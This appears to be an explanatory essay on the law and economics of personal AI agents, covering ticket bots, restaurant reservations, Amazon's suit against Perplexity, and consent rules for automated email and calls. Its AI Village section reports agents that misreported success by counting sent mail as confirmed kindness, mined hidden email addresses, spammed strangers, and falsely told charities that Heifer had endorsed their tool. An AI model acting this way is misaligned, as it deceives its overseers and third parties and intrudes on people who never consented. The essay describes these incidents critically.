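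New York took a different approach to restaurant tables, which resale sites had been offering for large sums. Its Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in February 2025, prohibits third-party services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. Penalties can reach 1,000 dollars per violation. Resale is therefore opt-in for the restaurant, and other diners have no say. Their interests partly match the restaurant's, though, because when a reseller fails to find a buyer, the restaurant loses business and other diners miss a table they could have had.

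### One ticket for one user

Both laws were written with resellers in mind, and they fit a personal agent badly. The table shows how they would likely apply to some things such an agent might do.

| What the agent does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Waits in the online queue under the user's name and buys one concert ticket | The BOTS Act allows it |
| Gets past a test meant to keep software out, then buys one ticket | May break the BOTS Act, which sets no minimum number of tickets |
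| Uses extra accounts to exceed the posted limit | Breaks the BOTS Act, even if the user never resells |
| Books a 20-person Pilates class the second booking opens | Outside the BOTS Act, since the class is too small |
| Books one restaurant table in New York for its user | Probably allowed, since the agent isn't offering reservations to the public |
| Offers the user's spare reservation on a resale site | The site breaks New York's law unless the restaurant has agreed |

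The second row is the most uncertain. Many ticket sites use puzzles to keep software out, and an agent that solves one has arguably got around a control, although its user could have solved the same puzzle legally. The agent could avoid the question by handing the puzzle to the user. The fifth row might also change if the company's main service were selling hard-to-get restaurant tables rather than offering a general assistant.

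An agent could therefore win almost every race it entered without breaking either law. A fan who has just missed out is no better off if 273 personal agents took one ticket each than if one broker took all 273. But with personal agents, 273 fans see the concert at the original price, while many of those who buy from the broker pay more than double. This is a good reason for the law to treat resale more harshly than buying for personal use. Shops can also set their own rules for agents, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's.

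The contest over who gets in can waste money even if everyone ends up with the same chance as before. Suppose 60 gym members want the 20 places in a class and are all equally quick at booking on their phones, so each has a one-in-three chance. If 10 of them get agents that always book first, those 10 are certain of a place, and the other 50 compete for the remaining 10, so their chance falls to one in five. Once 20 members have agents, nobody else gets in. That gives the rest a strong reason to get agents too, and when all 60 have equally fast ones, everybody is back at one in three. If each agent costs a dollar per class to run, the members together spend 60 dollars on each class without improving their chances.

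### Limits, lotteries and prices

If an agent asked the other 59 members to stand aside, they would refuse, because they want the class as much as the agent's user does. If each of them had a veto over who got a place, the room would stay empty. The gym can do better by choosing a rule that gives members no advantage for using an agent.

A purchase limit is the simplest rule, and it helps against hoarding. But limits often apply to each account, and the harm comes from people who control many accounts, as the 49 accounts suggest. A gym that knows its members can fairly easily limit each of them to one place, but a ticket site would have to check identity documents, with some loss of privacy. A limit doesn't help when 60 members each send an agent for one place, because none of them wants more than the limit allows.

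A lottery removes the advantage of speed. The gym accepts requests for a day and then draws 20 names, so each of the 60 applicants has a one-in-three chance whether they use an agent, a phone or the front desk. Hakimov, Heller, Kübler and colleagues (2021), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems*, analyzed this kind of system for bookings such as visa appointments. When bookings are first come, first served, a scalper can reserve a slot under a false name, find a customer, cancel the slot and instantly rebook it in the customer's name. In the proposed lottery, a canceled slot goes into the next draw, so the scalper can't be sure of delivering it. The researchers predicted from theory that scalpers would profit from first-come, first-served booking when demand was high but stay away from the lottery, and their laboratory experiments confirmed this.

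Agents could also spoil a lottery by making it too easy to enter. If the number of entrants rises from 60 to 180 because agents put their users' names down for every class they might attend, the chance of a place for somebody who really wants to go falls from one in three to one in nine. Some of the winners won't turn up, either. As with the hundred kitchen quotes, asking takes the user almost no effort. The gym could limit each member to three entries a week, or take a 5-dollar deposit and return it to everyone who loses the draw or attends the class. Either would make members more selective, but the limit is fairer to those who are short of money.

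The gym could also raise the price until only 20 people want to come. Booking quickly would then give no advantage, and scalpers would have no profit to make. Bhave and Budish, in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, studied auctions that Ticketmaster ran in the 2000s and found that they roughly doubled performers' revenue and nearly eliminated resale profits. The auctions never caught on, however. Fans pay a high price whether the money goes to the performer or to a broker, and a performer may want to keep some seats affordable. At the gym, the members with the least money would lose out, even if they wanted the class more than others did.

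For a popular class at a members' gym, a draw with limited entries looks like the best of these. Members who are free only on Thursdays, or who like being rewarded for planning ahead, may disagree. The gym could ask its members which system they prefer. One survey would take each of them a minute or two and the answer would apply to every later agent, which is a much better use of their time than a message about each booking. A survey is harder to arrange for a concert because the fans are not members of anything, so the performer and the venue have to choose for them.

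The gym's software has to enforce whichever rule the gym chooses. If four people were waiting for one free place and the gym drew lots, each would have a 25% chance. If an agent could still cancel a stranger's entry, doing so would raise its user's chance to 33% and reduce the stranger's to zero.

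## Amazon against Perplexity: whether a shop can refuse a customer's agent

Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity later released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant, which shopped there for users anyway. Amazon objected again, then sued in November 2025. The case tests whether a business's refusal to deal with an agent has any legal force when the customer has authorized that agent.

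### How the Assistant buys a kettle

Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome. Suppose a user logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a kettle under 40 dollars. The browser loads a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, such as opening a listing, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of this exchange.

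On this account, Perplexity's servers direct the visit but never contact Amazon's servers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Amazon replied that the Assistant was not a passive feature like that, because Perplexity's servers directed how it navigated the store.

Browsers send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string. Amazon said that doing so would have let it block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), and Perplexity may well have left the Assistant unidentified for that reason. Amazon also objected that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity answered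 that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Both companies' accusations could be true.

### March 2026: the customer's permission is not enough

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the part of the CFAA it used, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information. Amazon must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

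On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, and that permission from the account holders made no difference. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained.

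Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Users in that case had voluntarily shared their login details with an outside company. According to a summary on Mondaq, the court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that the company broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity had also continued after a warning.

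Chesney protected Amazon with what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, so Perplexity needed Amazon's agreement. This makes some sense, because customers can accept risks to their own accounts but not on behalf of the shop or its other users. If courts applied the rule widely, however, any website could veto any tool that its visitors use to read it.

The injunction had little effect because, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

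### August 2026: "a tool, not a person"

At the hearing in June, the judges seemed unsure how to think about the Assistant. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4, the court rejected the key analogy and set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts with the Supreme Court's definition of "access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which is entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this intentionally, and the court read that word as covering people and organizations. It excluded the Assistant because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions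 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court held that the user, whose browser communicates with Amazon, had accessed Amazon's servers. Perplexity had not, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering them.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because that opinion dealt mostly with authorization and little with access. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private suits, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted to expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in, as Amazon's reading might have done.

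Amazon's claim under California law failed because the court again held that the user was the relevant person. This part of the opinion is less convincing. California defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer, and its law also covers people who cause somebody else's access. Perplexity's servers choose the steps the Assistant takes, which sounds a lot like causing input.

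If a shopper wears a camera and follows an adviser's directions through an earpiece, most people would say that the shopper, not the adviser, has entered the shop. The answer is less obvious if the adviser can also move the shopper's legs. The Assistant is somewhere between the two, because the user sets the task but Perplexity's servers direct the steps. The court acknowledged that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for what an agent does.

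### The costs Amazon alleged

To keep the injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm (harm that money could not put right) and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it.

Amazon argued that the Assistant made shopping worse and so threatened Amazon's goodwill with customers. The court considered this rather abstract. A shop's reputation suffers when a customer orders one product and receives another, but people who choose to shop through the Assistant would blame the Assistant for a poor experience. The court also found limited evidence for the security risks Amazon alleged. An injunction, on the other hand, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

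The point about blame seems right when the complaint is about an ugly kettle. It's less persuasive when a password is stolen, because a customer who finds strange orders on an Amazon account will probably call Amazon first. The requirement of irreparable harm also excludes many real costs. If agents load a million extra pages, Amazon can work out the cost and claim it afterwards, so even good evidence of that cost might not have been enough to keep the injunction. Amazon failed to show that it needed a property rule for now, but that doesn't rule out a liability rule later.

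### What Amazon can still do

Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to reconsider the decision, FindLaw reports. In the petition, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, but the court denied the petition on September 10. The lawsuit continues in the district court. By September 21, Amazon had amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If the accusation concerns how the Assistant's requests reach Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the court limited its holding to the evidence before it.

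The court also declined to say whether a developer with more control over its agent would be "accessing" a site, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as tort law (the law of civil wrongs). It did not need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. ZwillGen lists contract, copyright and tort among the claims a website owner might still bring.

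A shop might sue for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property such as servers. In 2000, a court stopped an auction-comparison service whose software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because he had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. A claim over a shopping agent would probably depend on how much load the agent adds to the shop's servers.

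The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The court wanted to spare customers criminal liability, but by holding that they are the ones who access the site, it made them the obvious people to accuse of breaking those terms. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, wonders whether Amazon could bring claims against them. Suing thousands of customers would be very bad for business, but Amazon could easily close their accounts.

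Goldman also recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. The facts are murky, but as he reads them, the brokers operated the software while RMG continued to help them. The result suggests a software supplier can be liable even when its customers start the task, perhaps on grounds other than the CFAA. He thinks courts now have to look closely at how much a supplier does for its users, and that nobody can yet tell how much help makes a supplier liable.

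Amazon can also use technical measures to block agents without going to court. According to Constantin, it blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. Blocking is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, but it works only if the shop can recognize the agent, so an agent that might be blocked has a reason to look like an ordinary visitor.

### The case for a right to send an agent

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against letting shops alone decide whether to refuse a customer's agent. It argues that a person who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The agent exercises an entitlement the user already has, just as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. The paper treats choosing an agent as similar to choosing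 a browser, which a website shouldn't normally be able to dictate to its visitors.

An obvious objection is that services often forbid customers to share access with other people. A newspaper subscriber, for example, usually can't lend the account to a neighbor. Pattison and colleagues reply that the neighbor might otherwise have bought a subscription, whereas an AI agent is never a potential customer. But the company behind the agent may have its own interest in the access. Perplexity could benefit from screenshots of what people look at in Amazon's store, which was part of Amazon's complaint. Pattison and colleagues would say that an agent exceeds its authority if it also collects training data for its developer, so the right they argue for wouldn't protect it.

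They add two principles. First, agents should identify themselves and the people who authorized them, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Where a human could browse anonymously, the agent would show only that somebody had authorized it. Second, platforms should restrict agents only when there are concrete risks to address, and should use the least restrictive means that works. Legitimate grounds include server load, fraud and other people's privacy. Protecting a platform's competitive position is not a legitimate ground, and protecting its advertising revenue may not be either.

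By these standards, both companies in the case fall short. Perplexity didn't announce its agent, and Amazon tried to exclude it altogether instead of, say, limiting how many pages it could load. Each duty would also work badly without the other. If the law made agents identify themselves but let shops block them for any reason, honest agents would be the easiest to exclude. If it gave agents a right to enter without making them identify themselves, shops couldn't tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password.

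Pattison and colleagues accept that existing law gives users no such right and want legislators to change that. They think the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against platforms that secretly block agents, because that might count as deceiving customers. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, on closely related questions.

### What platforms reply

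Platforms base their case on ownership. Amazon pays for its servers, and American competition law does not generally require a company to help its rivals. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that Verizon's alleged failure to share its telephone network did not breach antitrust law. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law has long tolerated screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a site without the owner's agreement. But an agent that searches, compares and orders makes more demands on a site than an ad blocker, which mostly removes things from a page.

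Platforms also cite the cost of serving agents. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person to answer a single request. Suppose a page costs a shop a hundredth of a cent to serve. A person who looks at 15 pages costs it 0.15 cents, and an agent that loads 300 costs it 3 cents. That's trivial if the agent buys a kettle. But if it buys only once in a hundred visits, the shop spends 3 dollars on servers for each sale, which could be much of its profit on a cheap item. That expense would justify a limit on page loads or a small fee, but not a ban.

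Lost advertising could cost more, and other customers could bear some of that cost. Suppose advertisers pay a shop an average of 1 dollar for every order a human places and nothing for orders by agents. If a fifth of orders move to agents, the shop loses an average of 20 cents per order. It might then raise every price by 20 cents, so people who shop by hand would pay more and still see the ads. But a manufacturer that no longer pays a dollar to appear at the top of the page can afford to charge a dollar less. Much of the loss is therefore a transfer, like the one Pigou accepted in Ardrossan.

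Amazon also makes this choice for the businesses that sell through its store. A small manufacturer with a good, inexpensive kettle and no advertising budget might welcome agents that compare listings. If Amazon shuts those agents out, the manufacturer may lose sales without being consulted, so a platform's refusal can also harm third parties.

### How the rule changes what people build

The rule on whether a shop can refuse a customer's agent could affect more than who pays whom, even though Amazon and Perplexity can negotiate like Coase's rancher and farmer. The reason, according to *Delegation Rights*, is that people invest before they bargain, and they invest less if they expect somebody else to take the return.

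The model has a user, an agent company and a platform, each of which first chooses how much to invest. The user might spend time writing down preferences, the agent company might make its software more reliable, and the platform might improve fraud detection. If they all cooperate, they produce

$$V=B\,i_U^{\alpha_U}\,i_A^{\alpha_A}\,i_P^{\alpha_P}$$

where the three i's are the investments, each exponent shows how much that party's investment matters, and B sets the scale. The external cost K, which falls as the agent company invests more, comes off this, so V − K remains to be divided.

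The division follows the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. If the three parties joined a group one at a time, each would add some amount to the value the group could produce. Each party's share is the average amount it adds over the six possible orders of joining.

The law matters because it determines what the user and the agent company can achieve without the platform's cooperation:

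$$v_{UA}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the platform decides}\\ \lambda B\,i_U^{\alpha_U}\,i_A^{\alpha_A} & \text{if the user decides}\end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent works without the platform's help. In one of the six orders, the agent company arrives just after the user and receives v_UA. Under user control, it therefore collects an extra sixth of whatever its investment adds to v_UA. The same is true of the user, so both have a reason to invest more.

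The flaw in user control is that the agent company gets only a third of the benefit when it reduces K. Its share may be even smaller, because harm to an outsider, such as a stranger whose data leaks, doesn't necessarily reduce the total that the three parties divide.

Under a proposed compromise called "certified delegation", a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent keeps K below a set limit, but it could refuse agents that don't. In practice, certification would check that the user can withdraw permission and that the agent keeps records, limits its traffic, and collects no more data than it needs.

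The table shows the results for the paper's main set of illustrative parameter values. Several of the paper's published figures for investment, output and risk do not follow from its equations, so all the figures here are recalculated. The totals in the last column match the published ones.

| Who decides | Agent company's investment | Value V | External cost K | Total after investment costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
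| Platform | 1.01 | 10.5 | 0.050 | 8.78 |
| User | 1.08 | 10.9 | 0.048 | 8.99 |
| User, if the agent is certified | 1.96 | 13.6 | 0.031 | 9.86 |
| Best possible | 2.10 | 17.5 | 0.029 | 10.90 |

Certification does well mostly because it improves the agent's shopping, which has little to do with outsiders. Moving from user control to certification raises the total by 0.87, and the fall in K accounts for only about 0.017 of that, or 2%. The rest arises because the model treats safety and usefulness as a single investment, so a strict safety standard also forces the company to build a better shopper. *Delegation Rights* acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects. A real company could keep excellent records without making its agent any better at shopping. The agent company would also not choose to meet this standard without further help, such as a subsidy or lower fees, and the totals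 leave out the cost of running the certification system.

The best rule depends on the setting. When an agent compares kettles, the user and the agent create most of the benefit. But an agent that reads a person's messages on a social network also reads what their friends wrote, and the friends haven't authorized that. The argument for letting the platform refuse is stronger there, even though the platform might not be refusing for the friends' sake.

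### Rules, signatures and acceptances

Some shops already restrict automated access in their terms, and Pattison and colleagues cite Amazon and eBay as examples. Amazon's May 2025 conditions of use give customers no permission to use robots or similar tools for gathering data, though whether that wording covers an agent that only makes a purchase is open to argument. eBay's user agreement, as revised in early 2026, is clearer. It requires eBay's permission for "buy-for-me" agents and for any process that tries to place orders without human review.

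Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, took a milder approach in July 2025. It added a notice to its shops' robots.txt files, which hold instructions for automated visitors, ruling out agents that complete a payment without a final review step. An agent that fills the basket and leaves the last click to a person would seem to comply. The seller requires this confirmation for its own protection, since a user who checks the order is less likely to buy the wrong item and return it, but it also helps the user catch mistakes.

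Payment protocols, shared technical rules for how agents and shops deal with each other, can give the seller a say in each purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. In the original design, when the user is present, the shop cryptographically signs the contents and price of the basket, which commits it to supply the goods. The user then approves the same basket. A user who will be away can sign instructions beforehand, such as "a kettle for at most 40 dollars". If the shop isn't sure it can meet them, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

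OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. A shop opts in by connecting its own system. Under the original version, the agent sends each order to that system, which can decline it, or accept it, take the payment and arrange delivery.

Shops have always had the legal power to turn down orders. Software makes that power easier to use, because it can answer an agent in a fraction of a second. A house painter with suitable software could automatically decline a hundred requests for quotes overnight.

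But the seller's consent covers only the sale. An agent can load 300 pages of one shop's catalog and then buy from another shop, whose signature doesn't mean the first shop agreed to serve those pages. Other customers don't get a say either. If two people want the last kettle and one has a faster agent, the shop will sign that agent's basket, because it earns the same from either customer.

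## Automated email and phone calls: when the recipient must agree first

A shop can set its software to reject an agent's order, but a person usually learns of an agent's message by email or phone only when it arrives, and by then it has already taken some of their time. The law requires senders to get the recipient's consent before sending certain automated messages, but it did not require consent for the hundreds of emails that one group of agents sent over Christmas 2025.

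### The AI Village's thank-you notes

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue goals set by staff at the nonprofit Sage. On December 22, 2025, Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could that week. In his message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he told them that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

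The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to software developers, educators, craft bloggers and famous computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. The agents counted an act as verified if the email was in their own Sent folder, which was not what Binksmith had asked for. By Christmas Day, one running count had reached 157 acts. AI Digest's AI-written account, which may contain mistakes, mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

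One recipient was Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the agents' logs to reconstruct how Opus found Pike's address on Christmas Day and sent him six paragraphs of gratitude about six minutes later. Pike replied publicly with a stream of obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote only "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'".

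Opus probably read Abramov's and van Rossum's complaints the day after Christmas. AI Digest's timeline puts this at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean that Opus emailed Pike half an hour after two people had objected. But according to the logs, Opus didn't write to van Rossum until 18:28.

Nobody approved the individual emails. Binksmith set the goal, the agents chose the recipients, and the recipients lost time and were irritated. On December 26 the staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Binksmith replied to Willison that he expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal", but that people had reacted worse than the staff would have predicted. He is probably right about the time, since a few hundred emails at a minute each come to a few hours. But Pike was furious about what he thinks AI companies are doing to society and the planet, and a liability rule that paid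 him for his minute would not have addressed that.

Binksmith also conceded that the staff should probably have acted sooner, because the agents had done something similar before. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. They made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. The charity Heifer International replied twice, both times to turn down the agents' tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool or adopted it.

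Under the Village's current review process, described in Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent must send the staff the proposed recipient and text before it contacts a person, unless that person wrote first. The staff approve the message only if they expect it to provide substantial value to the recipient. They are checking on the recipient's behalf, whereas ChatGPT agent's confirmation prompt lets users check that an email is what they themselves want. The staff may misjudge what a stranger would welcome, but their review takes none of the stranger's time. The Village can manage this with fifteen or so agents, but a company with millions of users would have to leave most of the checking to software.

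Willison thinks people should make these decisions. In May 2026, Willison (2026) criticized an experiment with an AI-run café, whose agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes. These suppliers had at least agreed to do business with the café, but presumably not to help fix its agent's mistakes.

### Commercial email in the United States

The main American law on unwanted email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, lets senders email people until they opt out. It covers email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, so it doesn't apply to a thank-you note to a programmer. It also doesn't apply to a homeowner's request for a painter's quote, because the homeowner isn't selling anything.

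Where the Act does apply, it covers even a single email, including one sent from one company to another, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. Suppose a freelance photographer tells an agent to email 40 hotels offering her services. Every email must make clear that it is an ad, give her postal address and explain how to opt out. If a hotel opts out, she has ten business days to honor the request, and she may not pass on its address. The penalty can reach $53,088 for each email that breaks the rules. A business that hires somebody else to do its marketing stays responsible, so she could not easily blame the agent. She might be in more trouble if the agent had collected the addresses the way Opus did, since the FTC lists address harvesting among the practices that can bring criminal penalties.

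An opt-out protects the recipient only from each sender's second message onward. If 40 photographers' agents each write to a hotel once, the hotel receives all 40 emails however quickly it objects. A national do-not-email list would solve this, and Congress had the FTC study one. In 2004 the FTC advised against it, because spammers could use the list as a directory of working addresses. That risk might be smaller with agents, since the few large companies that supply most of them could check the list without showing it to their users.

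The hotel also can't sue under the Act. Only the FTC, some other authorities and internet providers can.

### Calls in an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 is much stricter. Except in emergencies, a caller who uses an artificial or prerecorded voice needs "prior express consent" to call a cellphone, a home landline or a hospital patient's room, among others, according to the statute's text on the government site govinfo. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) makes no exception for software that converses like a live person. It accepts that some AI calls are neither deceptive nor annoying, but lets the person called decide whether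 to receive them.

Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Because the sum is fixed, a lawsuit can be worthwhile even over a loss as small as the gym stranger's.

The consent rule applies even to a single call, whether or not the call is marketing. It doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, so an agent may call a restaurant's landline to book a table without anyone's prior consent. But the agent needs consent to call a cellphone, including one used for business, as many house painters' are. The FCC has long treated people who knowingly give out their number as having agreed to calls on it, and a painter with a number on the side of a van presumably wants customers to call. Whether the painter has also agreed to calls from customers' software is unclear. At $500 a call, a company whose agents make a million calls without valid consent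 could owe $500 million, so it would want to resolve the question first.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts in private suits need not follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, so judges could depart from the agency's 2024 ruling. They may choose not to, because a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision, which the FCC quoted, had already described an artificial voice as including humanlike sound that AI generates.

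Opting out has become somewhat harder. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes rules that were due to take effect on November 25. When a person objects to an informational call, such as a delivery notice, the caller may now apply the objection to that category of call only. Callers may also designate a single way to opt out, such as a website, if they disclose it clearly. Before, they had to accept any reasonable method, including a plain "stop calling me". An objection to a marketing call still ends all marketing calls from that caller.

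Political calls could move from opt-in to opt-out. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on cellphones without consent. It argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. Opponents pointed to New Hampshire in 2024, when thousands of voters got a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested they skip the primary. The petition offers opt-outs and limits on the number of calls, and The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed it as pending on October 20. As with the photographers, an opt-out would be weak protection, because an election year has many campaigns and each could call a person once before that person opted out.

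### Europe: mostly opt-in, but only for marketing

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires consent before anyone sends marketing to an individual by email or automated call. The main exception lets a business that obtained a customer's email address during a sale advertise similar products of its own until the customer objects. Each country decides how far to protect companies. France lets marketers email people at work about matters related to their jobs until they object, while Germany requires consent. The European Commission gave up on a planned replacement in 2025, so the directive remains in force. Since August 2026, French law has also required consent for sales calls to consumers made by humans.

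The photographer's 40 emails would therefore be legal in the United States and probably illegal in Germany. A private person's request for a quote is not marketing in either country, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that a company's offer to *buy* can count as advertising. It found that a car dealer who had published a fax number had implicitly agreed to receive inquiries about its cars, but that a football club that had published an email address had not agreed to receive a firm's proposal to place ads on the club's website.

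That seems a sensible way to think about agents. A painter who publishes an address invites questions about painting, and Rob Pike, whose address appeared in a code change, invited at most questions about the code. But this approach doesn't settle how many inquiries are too many. German law also now requires express consent for email advertising, so a court might reason differently today.

| What the agent does | United States | European Union |
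|---|---|---|
| Emails a stranger to advertise its user's services | Allowed until the stranger opts out | Needs consent, though some countries allow opt-out for businesses |
| Emails a painter about a private kitchen | Outside CAN-SPAM | Outside the marketing rules |
| Emails a programmer to say thank you | Outside CAN-SPAM | Outside the marketing rules, but data-protection law may apply |
| Phones a restaurant's landline in an AI voice to book a table | No consent needed | No consent needed, but the restaurant must learn that it is talking to an AI |
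| Phones a painter's cellphone in an AI voice | Needs consent, which a published number might supply | Same as for the restaurant |

The General Data Protection Regulation, the data-protection law in the third row, lets people object when an organization uses their personal data, including an email address. It mostly exempts individuals acting for private purposes, so it might help someone in Pike's position against a nonprofit but would do little against a fan using an agent.

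### How a business can decline an AI's call

Google lets businesses opt out of calls from its AI through the settings of their Google listing. In July 2025, it began letting people in the United States ask its search engine to phone local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, about prices and availability. That November, it added calls to shops to check whether a product was in stock. The AI announces itself at the start of each call.

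Google's setting works better than CAN-SPAM's opt-out in one respect, because a pet groomer who refuses once has refused calls on behalf of all Google's users. But the setting doesn't affect other companies' agents, and someone who builds a calling agent from general-purpose software may never check any opt-out list.

A groomer who wants the customers but not the interruptions can also publish prices online, which makes many of the calls unnecessary, or have an AI answer the phone, since the TCPA restricts only outgoing calls. Google could also reuse answers. If 50 people want to know whether a toy shop has a certain train set, one call in the morning could serve most of them, and the shop would spend two minutes on the phone instead of a hundred.

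### Mail providers count the complaints

Mail providers give email recipients a say that the law doesn't. Since February 2024, Google has applied rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must prove which domain their mail comes from. Their marketing messages need a one-click unsubscribe link, and they must honor unsubscribe requests within two days. They must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft began requiring large senders to authenticate their mail in 2025.

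If a sender breaks the rules, Gmail may reject its mail or put it in the spam folder. Three complaints per thousand messages can therefore be enough for a small minority of recipients to make a sender less likely to reach anyone. Unlike an unsubscribe request, a spam report also protects people who never saw the message. Reporting can be unfair to senders, since some people report newsletters they signed up for, but it takes the recipient one click and doesn't require a lawyer.

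Personal agents mostly escape this system. Suppose 10,000 users each have an agent ask 100 painters for quotes, all at Gmail addresses, and one painter in ten reports the message as spam. That is a million emails with a complaint rate of 10%, about 33 times the limit. If the agent company sent them from its own domain, Gmail would soon block it. But if each agent writes from its user's own mailbox, each mailbox sends only 100 emails, far below 5,000 a day. The AI Village's hundreds of notes over four days were also far below that number. Gmail's ordinary spam filters still apply to small senders, and Google can suspend an account, but then the user bears the consequences and the company that designed the agent may not notice.

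Google could instead count complaints by agent product. An agent that sends mail through Gmail's programming interface identifies itself to Google, so Google could add up the complaints across all of that agent's users and slow the agent down if there were too many. The company that makes the agent would then have a reason to make it send fewer and better requests. This wouldn't catch agents like the Village's, which clicked the buttons on the ordinary Gmail page as a person would.

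### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. In 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but not this one.

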